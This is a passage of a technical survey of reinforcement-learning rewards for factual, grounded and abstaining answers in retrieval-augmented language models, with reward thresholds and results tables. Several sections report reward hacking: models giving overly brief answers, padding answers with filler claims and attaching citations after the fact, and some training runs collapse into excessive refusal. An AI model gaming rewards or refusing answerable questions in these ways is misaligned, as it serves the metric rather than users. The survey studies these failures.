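Recent methods differ widely in how much they reward refusal. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a refusal half the reward of a correct answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets the reward for refusal midway between those for correct and wrong answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a refusal only slightly more than a wrong answer.

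| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, short answers | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 10% |
| TruthRL | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | Never |

Other terms in a reward can move the threshold. KnowRL's reward also includes the share of facts in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports. If that share is 0.3 higher when the reasoning ends in an answer than when it ends in a refusal, the threshold falls from 67% to 57%.

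With the binary reward, no answer can earn more than declining, so only the KL penalty keeps the model answering. At the optimum, the ratio of correct answers to refusals is the same as in the starting model. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, answers wrongly 55% and declines 5%. If training removed the wrong answers, the model would be correct 89% of the time and decline 11%. On a question where the starting model is correct 2% of the time, wrong 88% and declines 10%, the trained model would decline 83% of the time. The trained model's refusal rate therefore depends on how readily the starting model declines.

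This is an ideal, since no model can decline exactly the new questions it would get wrong, but *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports a similar result. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions on PopQA, a set of factual questions about mostly obscure subjects, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. That works out to about one correct answer lost for every 18 wrong answers avoided. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the ratio was about one to five. The prompts for both tests included an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

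### Missing documents and missing knowledge

A model can decline to answer because the retrieved documents lack the answer or because its own parameters do. Only the first reason applies when a user asks what year a bridge opened, the search returns only a document about its arch, and the model's parameters contain the correct year, 1932. A reward for correctness, such as TruthRL's, then favours answering, while a reward for staying within the evidence favours declining, even though the answer would be right.

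Which is better depends on the use. Someone with a casual question would probably want the date. A lawyer searching a set of contracts needs to know if a clause is missing, and an answer from the model's memory could hide that.

### Three payoffs in TruthRL

Wei and colleagues compare their reward with a two-valued one that gives −1 to wrong answers and refusals alike. Suppose that a group of eight responses contains one correct answer, one refusal and six wrong answers. GRPO then computes these advantages:

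| Response | TruthRL reward | Advantage | Two-valued reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +2.33 | 1 | +2.65 |
| Declined | 0 | +0.90 | −1 | −0.38 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.54 | −1 | −0.38 |

The two-valued reward makes the refusal less likely, along with the wrong answers. TruthRL makes it more likely, because the refusal scores above the group's average. Under TruthRL, a refusal scores below the average only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones, which is the 50% threshold again. This example is therefore an exception to Wei and colleagues' statement that any group containing a correct answer discourages refusal.

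They trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a benchmark for retrieval-augmented question answering, and tested it on that benchmark and three other question sets. The table gives averages over all four, as percentages of questions.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| With documents, before training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| With documents, two-valued reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
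| With documents, TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| From memory, before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| From memory, two-valued reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| From memory, TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

When the model had documents to read, TruthRL increased both correct answers and refusals, so the model also learned to use the documents better. When it answered from memory, TruthRL mostly turned wrong answers into refusals. The two-valued reward still produced the most correct answers in both settings. TruthRL scores clearly best on the paper's main measure, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, but that measure uses the same weights as TruthRL's reward. A user who checks every answer anyway might prefer the model trained with the two-valued reward, which always guesses.

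Changing the payoff for declining gives a rough test of the threshold formula. These results are for CRAG, with documents:

| Payoff for declining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the payoff for declining from 0 to 0.5 made the model decline another 9.7% of questions and lowered the share it answered correctly by 6.1 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, the model had been right on about 63% of the questions it newly declined, which is between the thresholds of 50% and 75%. For the increase from −0.5 to 0, the equivalent figure is only 13%, well below the predicted range of 25% to 50%. At the lowest payoff, the model apparently still guessed on many questions it should have declined.

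The choice of verifier also affects how often a model declines to answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a simple rule-based check, the trained model gave no correct answers and declined about 96% of the questions, probably because the rule rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. If a check accepts only half of all correct answers, a model that is right 90% of the time earns the reward only 45% of the time, and declining becomes the better choice.

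Wei and colleagues also tried basing the reward on what the model knew. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and labelled the question as beyond the model's knowledge if all of them were wrong. Giving a reward of +1 for declining to answer those questions lowered the average score (correct minus wrong) from 25.6 to 23.2. They suspect that the labels go out of date as the model learns.

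### KnowRL and the limits of a threshold

KnowRL trains models that reason at length and then answer from memory. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions, the training reduced a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7%. Correct answers stayed at 1.7% while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, so the model gave fewer wrong answers only because it refused more often.

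At a threshold of 67%, a model with so little knowledge should decline almost every question. It still answered 59% of them and got about 97% of those wrong. The formula gives the best policy for a set of payoffs, but training can end far from that policy. Training can also make a model refuse too often, as Amatya and colleagues found when runs with the released learning rate collapsed into refusals.

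KnowRL's fact check on the reasoning seems to contribute little to this result. With the payoffs for answers but no fact check, 60.7% of answers were wrong, which is within the margin of error of the full method's figure on a test of 300 questions. With the fact check but no payoffs for answers, 80.7% were wrong. When Ren and colleagues changed the payoff for declining from +1 to −1, which lowers the threshold for answering to zero, 78.7% were wrong. In a further experiment with this negative payoff, refusals rose early in training and then fell as the model learned to guess.

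### Short and long answers

Wang and colleagues' study uses a much lower threshold for short answers, 10%, and has no KL penalty. Qwen3-4B still declined about 85% of the SimpleQA questions after training, up from 27%. It got about 12% of its remaining attempts right, so its accuracy was at least near the level above which answering earns more reward than declining. On TriviaQA, which has easier factual questions, wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%.

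In a TriviaQA training run, another model, MiMo-7B, learned to decline before it learned to answer better. Wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 steps while accuracy hardly changed, rising only after the error rate had levelled off. This order makes sense because the model can use the same short refusal for every question but needs different knowledge for each correct answer.

Whether a model learns to decline unanswerable questions may depend heavily on the prompt. In one experiment, only half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers tested the model without that instruction, it declined none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt.

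For long answers, their reward is 1 if the evidence supports every claim and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for a lack of detail. Their evaluation counts a refusal as fully correct because it contains no claims. If the training reward also counts refusals as correct but deducts the full 0.2 for lack of detail, a refusal earns 0.8. Even a richly detailed answer then has a higher expected reward than a refusal only if there is more than an 80% chance that all its claims are supported. The same model would face a threshold of only 10% on short-answer questions.

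When Qwen3-4B was asked for biographies, the share of its responses without an error rose from 5% to 44% after training, but the model had learned to decline about 30% of the requests, so refusals probably account for most of the 44%. When the model had a long document to answer from, the share of error-free responses rose from 47.1% to 79.4%, while the average number of claims fell from 8.5 to 4.2. Wang and colleagues call the overly brief answers reward hacking. Rewarding the model for matching the original model's number of claims produced longer answers, but they were the least accurate.

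### Two stages in Ground-GRPO

Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, base refusal on the documents. Their method, Ground-GRPO, first trains on 300 questions whose answers are in the documents supplied:

| Stage one | Reward |
|---|---|
| A statement contains a reference answer | +0.5 |
| That statement has a correct citation | +0.5 |
| That statement has an incorrect citation | −0.5 |
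| A statement contains no reference answer | 0 |
| The output has the required format | +1 |
| The markers around the reasoning and the answer each appear exactly once | Up to +1 |

If the format is wrong, the response can earn only the last item. An incorrect citation cancels the reward for a correct statement.

The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable from the documents. It keeps the first-stage rewards for answerable questions and adds a refusal score. A program measures how closely the response matches a standard refusal sentence, from 0 to 1, and treats anything above 0.85 as a refusal:

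| Stage two | The model declines | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| The documents contain the answer | 0 | +0.5 |
| The documents lack the answer | The match score, 0.85 to 1 | 0 |

Whether the model should answer now depends on the probability $q$ that the documents contain the answer. If $V$ is the expected reward from its statements and citations when they do, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing once $q$ exceeds about $1/(1.5+V)$. For one correct, well-cited statement, $V$ is 1 and the threshold is 40%. If the citation is wrong, $V$ is 0 and the threshold is 67%. Removing the penalty for wrong citations would lower the 67% threshold to 50%. When Sim and colleagues removed it, their models answered nearly every question.

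The matching rule misclassifies a refusal in unusual wording as an answer, so the refusal earns nothing when the documents lack the answer and +0.5 when they contain it.

Sim and colleagues measured results by averaging three scores, for correct answers, appropriate refusals and citations. Models that reason before answering gained 11.5 points on average, and ordinary instruction-tuned models gained 7.0. The reasoning models improved on all three scores, most of all on refusals (15.2 points), while the instruction-tuned models improved mainly on citations.

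The average for instruction-tuned models does not show that one of them, LLaMA-3.1-8B, failed completely to learn when to refuse. It answered only 1–4% of the questions before training and 100% afterwards. Its refusal score on ASQA was 39.15, the score a model gets by never refusing.

| Percentage of questions | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable from the documents | 64.4 | 29.5 | 20.7 |
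| Answered by LLaMA after Ground-GRPO | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Answered after imitating GPT-4, then Ground-GRPO | 56.7 | 40.9 | 34.0 |

Sim and colleagues attribute the result to answering without reasoning, but it could also come from how GRPO works. The first stage rewards only answers, so a model that initially refuses nearly every question would learn to stop refusing. If none of the eight responses to an unanswerable question is then a refusal, the second stage has no refusal to reinforce. The last row of the table fits this explanation, because a model that had first imitated GPT-4's answers and refusals kept refusing. However, this LLaMA model scored higher overall on ASQA and QAMPARI with imitation alone than with imitation followed by Ground-GRPO, and about the same on ELI5.

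For reasoning models, the two stages together worked better than either alone. On ExpertQA, which none of the models had trained on, Qwen3-8B answered 83% of the questions before training, 99% after the first stage alone, 81% after the second alone and 53% after both. About 31% of the questions were answerable, so the model answered too often even after both stages.

Some refusals contradicted the model's reasoning. When asked who had scored the most goals in world football, one model concluded from its sources that Josef Bican had, with 805, but then replied that it couldn't find an answer. Adding a reward for consistency between reasoning and decision raised agreement between them by 8% but lowered the overall score by 1.2%.

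### Selecting evidence and declining in GRACE

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model jointly to select evidence and to choose between answering and declining. Zhao and colleagues run several search systems on each training question. They make sure that the results include the passages with the answer for half of the examples, and replace those passages with distracting ones for the other half. The model therefore has to check whether a relevant-looking passage answers the question. If the unanswerable questions came with random documents, it could learn to decline whenever the documents looked off-topic.

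The model must either quote its evidence or state that the evidence is insufficient. The reward depends on that choice:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | 0 |
| Valid format, wrong choice | 0.5 |
| Correctly reports insufficient evidence | 1.5 |
| Correctly chooses to use the evidence | 1.5 plus a content score |

The content score measures how much the quoted evidence and the answer overlap with the reference versions. A response gets this score only if it correctly chooses between using the evidence and refusing, so a correct guess can't make up for answering when evidence is missing. If the expected content score is $R_c$, using the evidence has a higher expected reward than refusing when the chance that the evidence is sufficient exceeds $1/(2+R_c)$. This threshold is one half when $R_c = 0$ and one third when $R_c = 1$.

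After reporting that the evidence is insufficient, the model can still offer an answer from memory, which doesn't affect the reward. In the bridge example, it could say that the documents don't give the date but that it believes the bridge opened in 1932. The reader gets a possible answer and knows that the documents don't support it, but nothing in the training encourages the model to get that answer right.

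Zhao and colleagues tested the method on QASPER, which has questions about research papers, and on HotpotQA. The table gives the percentage of responses that a judge model accepted. For unanswerable questions, a response had to indicate that the evidence was insufficient.

| | QASPER, answerable | QASPER, unanswerable | HotpotQA, answerable | HotpotQA, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompting only | 78.8 | 42.2 | 89.5 | 60.8 |
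| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on the same data | 62.3 | 67.3 | 84.1 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3 | 74.9 | 91.6 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompting only | 70.6 | 30.7 | 27.4 | 89.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE | 70.1 | 74.5 | 88.9 | 44.6 |
| Search-R1, 7 billion parameters | 61.0 | 33.1 | 78.7 | 47.6 |

GRACE greatly improved refusals on QASPER but made answering slightly worse. Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy there rose only from 72.5% to 74.4%, because 83% of the test questions were answerable. On HotpotQA, the Llama model went from declining too often to answering too often, a milder version of the shift seen with Ground-GRPO.

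Search-R1 was trained with exact match, so its weak results on unanswerable questions are unsurprising. The test also disadvantaged it by allowing only one turn and counting a request for another search as a refusal. In normal use, the model could search again before refusing.

The method needs labels for the key evidence behind every training question, and these labels can be incomplete. If the program removes the labelled passage but another page also contains the answer, the reward penalizes the model for finding it.

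## Rewarding answers that depend on the retrieved documents

A model that learned during training when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened can answer "1932" without using the retrieved documents, then cite one that gives the same date. This answer still scores well under all the rewards above.

Whether the model answers from memory or from the documents hardly matters for the opening date, but it matters when the two disagree. Suppose the bridge toll has just risen from $4 to $5 (invented figures) and the search returns a page with the new toll. A model that depends on the page answers $5, and one that relies on memory answers $4. A correctness reward penalizes the $4 answer, but such questions may be rare in training. If the remembered answer is still right for 95% of questions, answering from memory earns 95% of the available reward. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites evidence that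 fine-tuning a model largely on questions it can already answer makes it rely more on memory.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with two contexts, one that contains the answer and one that doesn't. A model passes if it answers correctly from the first and declines to answer from the second. Gemma-4-31B passed on 70.7% of pairs built from original passages, but on only 34.8% of pairs built from passages with altered facts. The rate at which it chose correctly between answering and declining fell much less, from 75.7% to 69.7%. Most of the drop in passes therefore came from answers that didn't match the altered passage, and many of these were probably remembered facts.

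### Citations attached afterwards

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this behaviour post-rationalization. To test for it, the researchers append a statement from a model's answer to a document that the model did not cite for that statement, then ask the question again.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model first correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added only four words, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article was still available.

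Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model to give correct answers, including Search-R1, did no better, and the only statistically significant change was for the worse. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the starting model's rate was 14.0% and the agents' rates were between 12.8% and 14.7%. The study could reliably detect changes of about seven points, so it could have missed a cut of a third in the rate. The agents also had to work from fixed documents and could not run searches as they had learned to do.

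A citation that moves shows that the model matches citations to wording, but not where the answer came from. The model could have read the article about Ledger and still chosen its citation by wording. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the altered passage does contain the claim's words, so citing it could count as following instructions. They propose planting text during training and penalizing the policy whenever its citation moves. That might produce steadier citations, but a model that answers from memory and then cites the best source would still avoid the penalty.

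### VERITAS and the links in a transcript

A search agent's transcript alternates between reasoning, search queries and retrieved text, and ends with an answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces VERITAS, which scores the links between these parts.

| Link | What the score tests | How the program computes it | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text to reasoning | The reasoning takes the search results into account | A judge model, or a smaller model trained to imitate it | 0.05 |
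| Reasoning to answer | The last piece of reasoning supports the answer | A check that the answer's text appears in that reasoning | 0.02 |
| Reasoning to search query | The query follows from the reasoning before it | An entailment model or a judge model | 0 |

The third link has no weight because existing agents already scored well on it. They scored worst on the first. In one example, the question was what title Louisa Goldman's husband held. Search-R1 retrieved a page that named Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as a banker's parents, but wrote in its reasoning that there was no information about her husband. It answered "partner", which was her son's position.

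Using a large judge model throughout training would be too slow, so Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 24,000 judgments from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It agreed with a human annotator on 91 of 100 examples. The full reward is

$$R=R_{\text{EM}}+0.05\,R_{\text{info-think}}+0.02\,R_{\text{think-answer}}$$

where $R_{\text{EM}}$ is exact match. If each part ranges from 0 to 1, a correct answer with perfect links earns 1.07, a correct answer with no links earns 1, and a wrong answer with perfect links earns 0.07. The link terms therefore mostly separate answers that are equally correct. Training uses exact match alone for one pass through the data, then gradually adds the other terms.

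The table gives percentages averaged over seven question-answering datasets. Search-R1 receives the format reward in the second row for laying out its transcript correctly.

| Training | Exact match | Retrieved text to reasoning | Reasoning to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6 | 36.3 | 15.0 |
| VERITAS, first link only | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
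| VERITAS, both links | 44.5 | 69.3 | 87.0 |
| VERITAS, first link from the start | 43.3 | 76.6 | – |

The gain in accuracy is small but seems stable, since three further runs with the first link scored between 44.2 and 44.6. Rewarding the second link as well made almost no difference. Rewarding the first link from the start produced the highest link score but lost most of the gain, which Zhou and colleagues describe as reward hacking. Weights above 0.05 also reduced performance. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports a similar conflict in a different setting, where giving correctness and faithful reasoning equal weight left correctness flat.

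The same small model supplied the reward and measured the improvement on the first link, so some of the gain could come from the policy learning that model's mistakes.

A more basic problem is that the first link score measures whether an agent writes about the documents, not whether its answer depends on them. The agent with the format reward matched the accuracy of the ordinary Search-R1, but its link scores were far lower. Zhou and colleagues found that it often started its next search without discussing the results of the last one. It almost certainly still used those results, since a model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine averaged only 27.6% on the same datasets.

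An agent can also write about documents that it doesn't need. Under its instructions, the judge checks only whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information. "Document 1 gives 1932, so the bridge opened in 1932" would pass even if the model would have answered 1932 without the document. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a general limit of reward models, which receive only the generated text and not the computation behind it.

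### CTRL-RAG and the missing document

A more direct test of dependence is to take a document away. In CTRL-RAG, Tan and colleagues compute how likely the model was to write its answer with all the documents present, then compute the likelihood of the same answer with one supporting document removed. The difference is the evidential contribution:

$$\mathcal{E}(y)=\log P(y\mid q,D)-\min_{d\in D^+}\log P(y\mid q,D\setminus\{d\})$$

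Here $q$ is the question, $D$ is the full set of documents and $D^+$ contains those that the training data labels as supporting. The minimum selects the document whose removal lowers the likelihood most. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the reward is

$$R_{\text{CLR}}(y)=\begin{cases}\mathcal{E}(y)/\sqrt{T} & \mathcal{E}(y)>1\\[1mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The toll question makes a convenient example, with invented probabilities. Document 1 gives the new toll of $5, and the model remembers $4.

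| Answer | Tokens | Probability with document 1 | Probability without it | Evidential contribution | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The toll is $5. | 9 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 3.40 | 1.13 |
| The toll is $4. | 9 | 0.10 | 0.70 | −1.95 | 0 |
| According to document 1, the toll has risen to $5. | 16 | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 5.30 | 1.32 |

The version that also uses correctness rescales these rewards so that the lowest in the group is 0 and the highest is 1, then multiplies each by 1 if the answer is correct or 0 if it is wrong. The final rewards are 0.86, 0 and 1.

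For the well-known opening date, the probability of answering 1932 might be 0.9 with the document and 0.6 without it. The contribution is 0.41, below the threshold of 1, so the answer gets a reward of 0. If no answer in the group passes the threshold, they all get 0, whether right or wrong, and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore concentrates on questions where the documents make an answer much more likely.

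The measure can reward an answer too little or too much. If two documents give the new toll, removing either one barely changes the answer's likelihood, so an answer taken entirely from the documents could receive no reward. Copying can inflate the score, because an answer that repeats a passage's unusual wording becomes much less likely when that passage is removed, even if the model would have stated the same fact in other words without it.

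Longer answers accumulate a contribution over more tokens. Without the division by $\sqrt{T}$, the answers became repetitive and kept reaching the length limit. Dividing by $T$ instead stopped them from growing at all. With the square root, they lengthened at first and then levelled off. Tan and colleagues also had to drop the KL penalty, because training collapsed within 20 steps at every weight they tried, from 0.01 to 0.05.

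They trained two Qwen3 models and tested them on seven benchmarks. One of these, PRGB, uses placeholders to prevent a model from answering from memory. These are the accuracies when the models reasoned before answering:

| Reward | 8 billion parameters, all tests | 8 billion, PRGB | 30 billion parameters, all tests | 30 billion, PRGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 81.6 | 84.7 | 80.3 | 84.5 |
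| Correctness | 83.6 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 85.9 |
| Correctness and citations | 83.9 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Likelihood contrast | 83.8 | 88.1 | 85.0 | 89.5 |
| Likelihood contrast × correctness | 85.0 | 89.4 | 84.9 | 88.9 |

The combined reward beat correctness alone by about three points on PRGB, the most relevant test. When the models answered without reasoning, it led by 1.0 point for the smaller model and 2.6 points for the larger.

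Tan and colleagues also found that their final model was 83.8% accurate with documents and 27.9% accurate without them, a gap of 55.9 points. The gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a publicly released model, was 42.9 points. The larger gap shows that the trained model benefits more from documents, but Tan and colleagues did not report the gap for a model trained on correctness alone, which may also have learned to read documents better.

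Other researchers use deletion to study systems that are already trained. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) measures a similar drop in likelihood to estimate which documents a text relied on. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a search agent's results and reruns the agent from that point. Unlike the likelihood of a fixed answer, a rerun shows whether the agent would have reached a different answer, but it takes much more compute because every deletion needs a new run.

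### Scoring each sentence of the reasoning

Rewarding only the final answer also reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. *FaithRL* (2026) calls correct answers that follow unfaithful reasoning "lucky guesses", and *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) finds them in small reasoning models that answer from a supplied text.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, later retitled *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, score every sentence of the reasoning. A verifier gives sentence $z_j$ a score $f(z_j)$ of +1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. The reward for a response with $N$ sentences is

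$$R(y)=R_{\text{answer}}(y)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(z_j)$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the evidence gives the bridge's correct opening date and the correct span of its arch, and a model reasons as follows:

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| The question asks for an opening date. | 0 |
| The bridge opened on 19 March 1932. | +1 |
| Its arch spans 900 metres. | −1 |
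| So the bridge opened in 1932. | +1 |

The average is 0.25, and with a correct final answer the reward is 1.25.

Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence in a response the same advantage, but their method, FSPO, then adjusts it sentence by sentence. If this response has an advantage of +0.8, the false sentence about the arch gets −0.8 and the other three keep +0.8. In a response with an advantage of −0.8, supported sentences get +0.8. Because FSPO changes only the sign, a supported sentence gets as large an advantage in a very bad response as in a very good one, and almost none in an average one.

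Li and Ng trained on 2,000 factual questions with Wikipedia evidence and 8,000 mathematics problems. The first three columns give results on tests of truthfulness, and MATH-500 is a mathematics benchmark.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 | 48.0 | 39.5 | 35.7 |
| After FSPO | 58.4 | 83.0 | 52.0 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 | 33.1 |
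| After FSPO | 41.1 | 67.1 | 42.0 | 68.3 |

These are large gains, but they include the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison on HaluEval-QA, FSPO outperformed GRPO when both used the same total reward, so changing the advantages seems to help. On HaluEval-QA, the model picks the correct one of two answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. Llama initially scored 36.7%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable reply. If so, some of its gain came from learning to follow the format.

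Li and Ng motivate the method with evidence that training for reasoning increases hallucination. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.2 on TruthfulQA, against 53.0 for DeepSeek-V3. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) finds that the effect depends on how the model is trained. Fine-tuning on examples and then applying reinforcement learning generally reduced hallucination, but imitating another model's reasoning increased it, as did reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. Many of the models Li and Ng compared were trained by imitation.

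FSPO rewards sentences that the evidence supports, even if the model didn't use the evidence to write them. A sentence recalled from memory gets +1 if the evidence happens to entail it. The three truthfulness tests don't supply retrieved documents, so their results can't show whether the trained model relies more on documents.

### When the document is wrong

Suppose the only document about the opening date wrongly gives 1923, and the training data labels that document as supporting. CTRL-RAG's likelihood contrast then rewards the answer 1923. Multiplying the contrast by correctness removes that reward, but the correct answer, 1932, also gets 0 because the document makes that answer less likely. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalize correct answers that contradict a false document.

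Even without such training, models often follow false documents. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024), GPT-4o-mini answered 81.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly from memory, 96.0% with a correct document and 12.3% with a false one. *When to Trust Context* (2025) found that resistance to false text depends on how well a model knows the fact. The model it tested soon rejected altered versions of facts it knew well as the alterations grew larger, but it followed altered versions of facts it knew weakly over 70% of the time, even when the alterations were extreme.

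Researchers disagree about what a model should do in these cases. *Context-DPO* (2024) builds pairs of answers for DPO from ConFiQA, a dataset of passages with altered facts. The preferred answer follows the altered passage, and the rejected one, labelled "stubborn", gives the true fact. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tests its method on the same dataset but counts the true fact as correct.

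That second method, Knowledgeable-R1, samples some answers with the documents and some without. Suppose the correct answer is 1932, but the retrieved document gives 1923 and all four answers written with it repeat the error. Ordinary GRPO gives all four a reward of 0, so they provide no training signal. If three of four answers written without the document are correct, Knowledgeable-R1 pools all eight rewards, which gives a mean of 0.375 and an advantage of +1.29 for each correct answer. It then trains the model to write those answers when the document is present.

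| Method | Accuracy with misleading documents |
|---|---|
| Prompting with the documents | 8.1 |
| GRPO with the documents | 19.7 |
| Prompting with the question only | 25.8 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 37.3 |

The paper reports no loss of accuracy when the documents are correct. Still, the trained model got almost two thirds of the misleading cases wrong.

The weak result for GRPO fits an experiment in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026). They trained small models on puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working. Rewarding success taught the models when to switch tools, but only if they already tried the right alternative often enough. Likewise, a model that almost never contradicts its documents gives GRPO few successful examples to reinforce.

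Training a model only against misleading hints can also teach it to distrust all context, according to *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), which adds matched examples with correct and irrelevant context to prevent this. Models already show some unwanted resistance to documents. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared summaries of documents that were identical except for the truth of the main claim. The models represented a document less faithfully when its claim conflicted with what they had learned, and reasoning before summarizing made the problem worse.

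The new toll and the wrong opening date both come from documents that contradict the model's memory. Only the toll document is correct, so a model that always follows the document or always relies on memory will get one of the two answers wrong. To learn when to follow the document, a model would need training examples of both kinds, along with clues such as when each page was published, who published it and whether other sources agree.

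## Combining accuracy with detail, relevance and readability

An answer can take every fact from the right document and still stray from the question or contain too much jargon to follow. To prevent this, a reward has to combine several scores, and the way it combines them determines which quality suffers when the policy can't improve them all. Tan and colleagues describe a weighted sum of citation and correctness scores as the usual design. Some designers instead let one score count only if another is high enough, and others train for different qualities in separate stages.

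### Accuracy, detail and relevance in one sum

Chen and colleagues, whose models answer from memory, add three terms:

$$R=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{a judge prefers the answer to the original model's}]$$

S and T are VeriScore's counts of supported and total claims. The first term rewards accuracy. The second rewards detail with diminishing returns, since doubling the number of supported claims adds only about two thirds of λ. The third adds μ if the original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judges the response better than its own answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1 instead of the sum.

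The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, a stronger judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
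| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Chen and colleagues found that, without the relevance term, the detail term led the model to add general statements with little bearing on the question. The detail term added 8.3 supported claims per answer and only 0.4 unsupported ones, so about 95% of the extra claims were supported, but the win rate dropped to 36.9%. With the relevance term, it added 3.8 supported claims and 2.0 unsupported ones. Facts about the subject are evidently harder to get right than generalities, so some of the precision that a model loses by staying on topic came from general statements of little value.

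Chen and colleagues chose the version without the detail term as their main model, so their headline results come from only two of the three reward terms. That model gained 23.1 points in precision and produced 23% more supported claims, with no loss of helpfulness.

The relevance term also accounts for much of this model's advantage over DPO. The DPO pairs reflected only precision, and DPO reached almost the same precision (67.8) but a win rate of only 37.8%. GRPO with precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%, so about two thirds of the 16.6-point gap came from adding relevance. The researchers had no human ratings to confirm these win rates.

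### When filler pays

If an answer contains 22 claims, 20 of them supported, and the policy adds 20 true filler claims, the accuracy term rises from 20/23 to 40/43, a gain of 0.061. The logarithm rises from 3.04 to 3.71.

| λ | Gain in accuracy | Gain in detail | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.061 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.067 | 0.13 |

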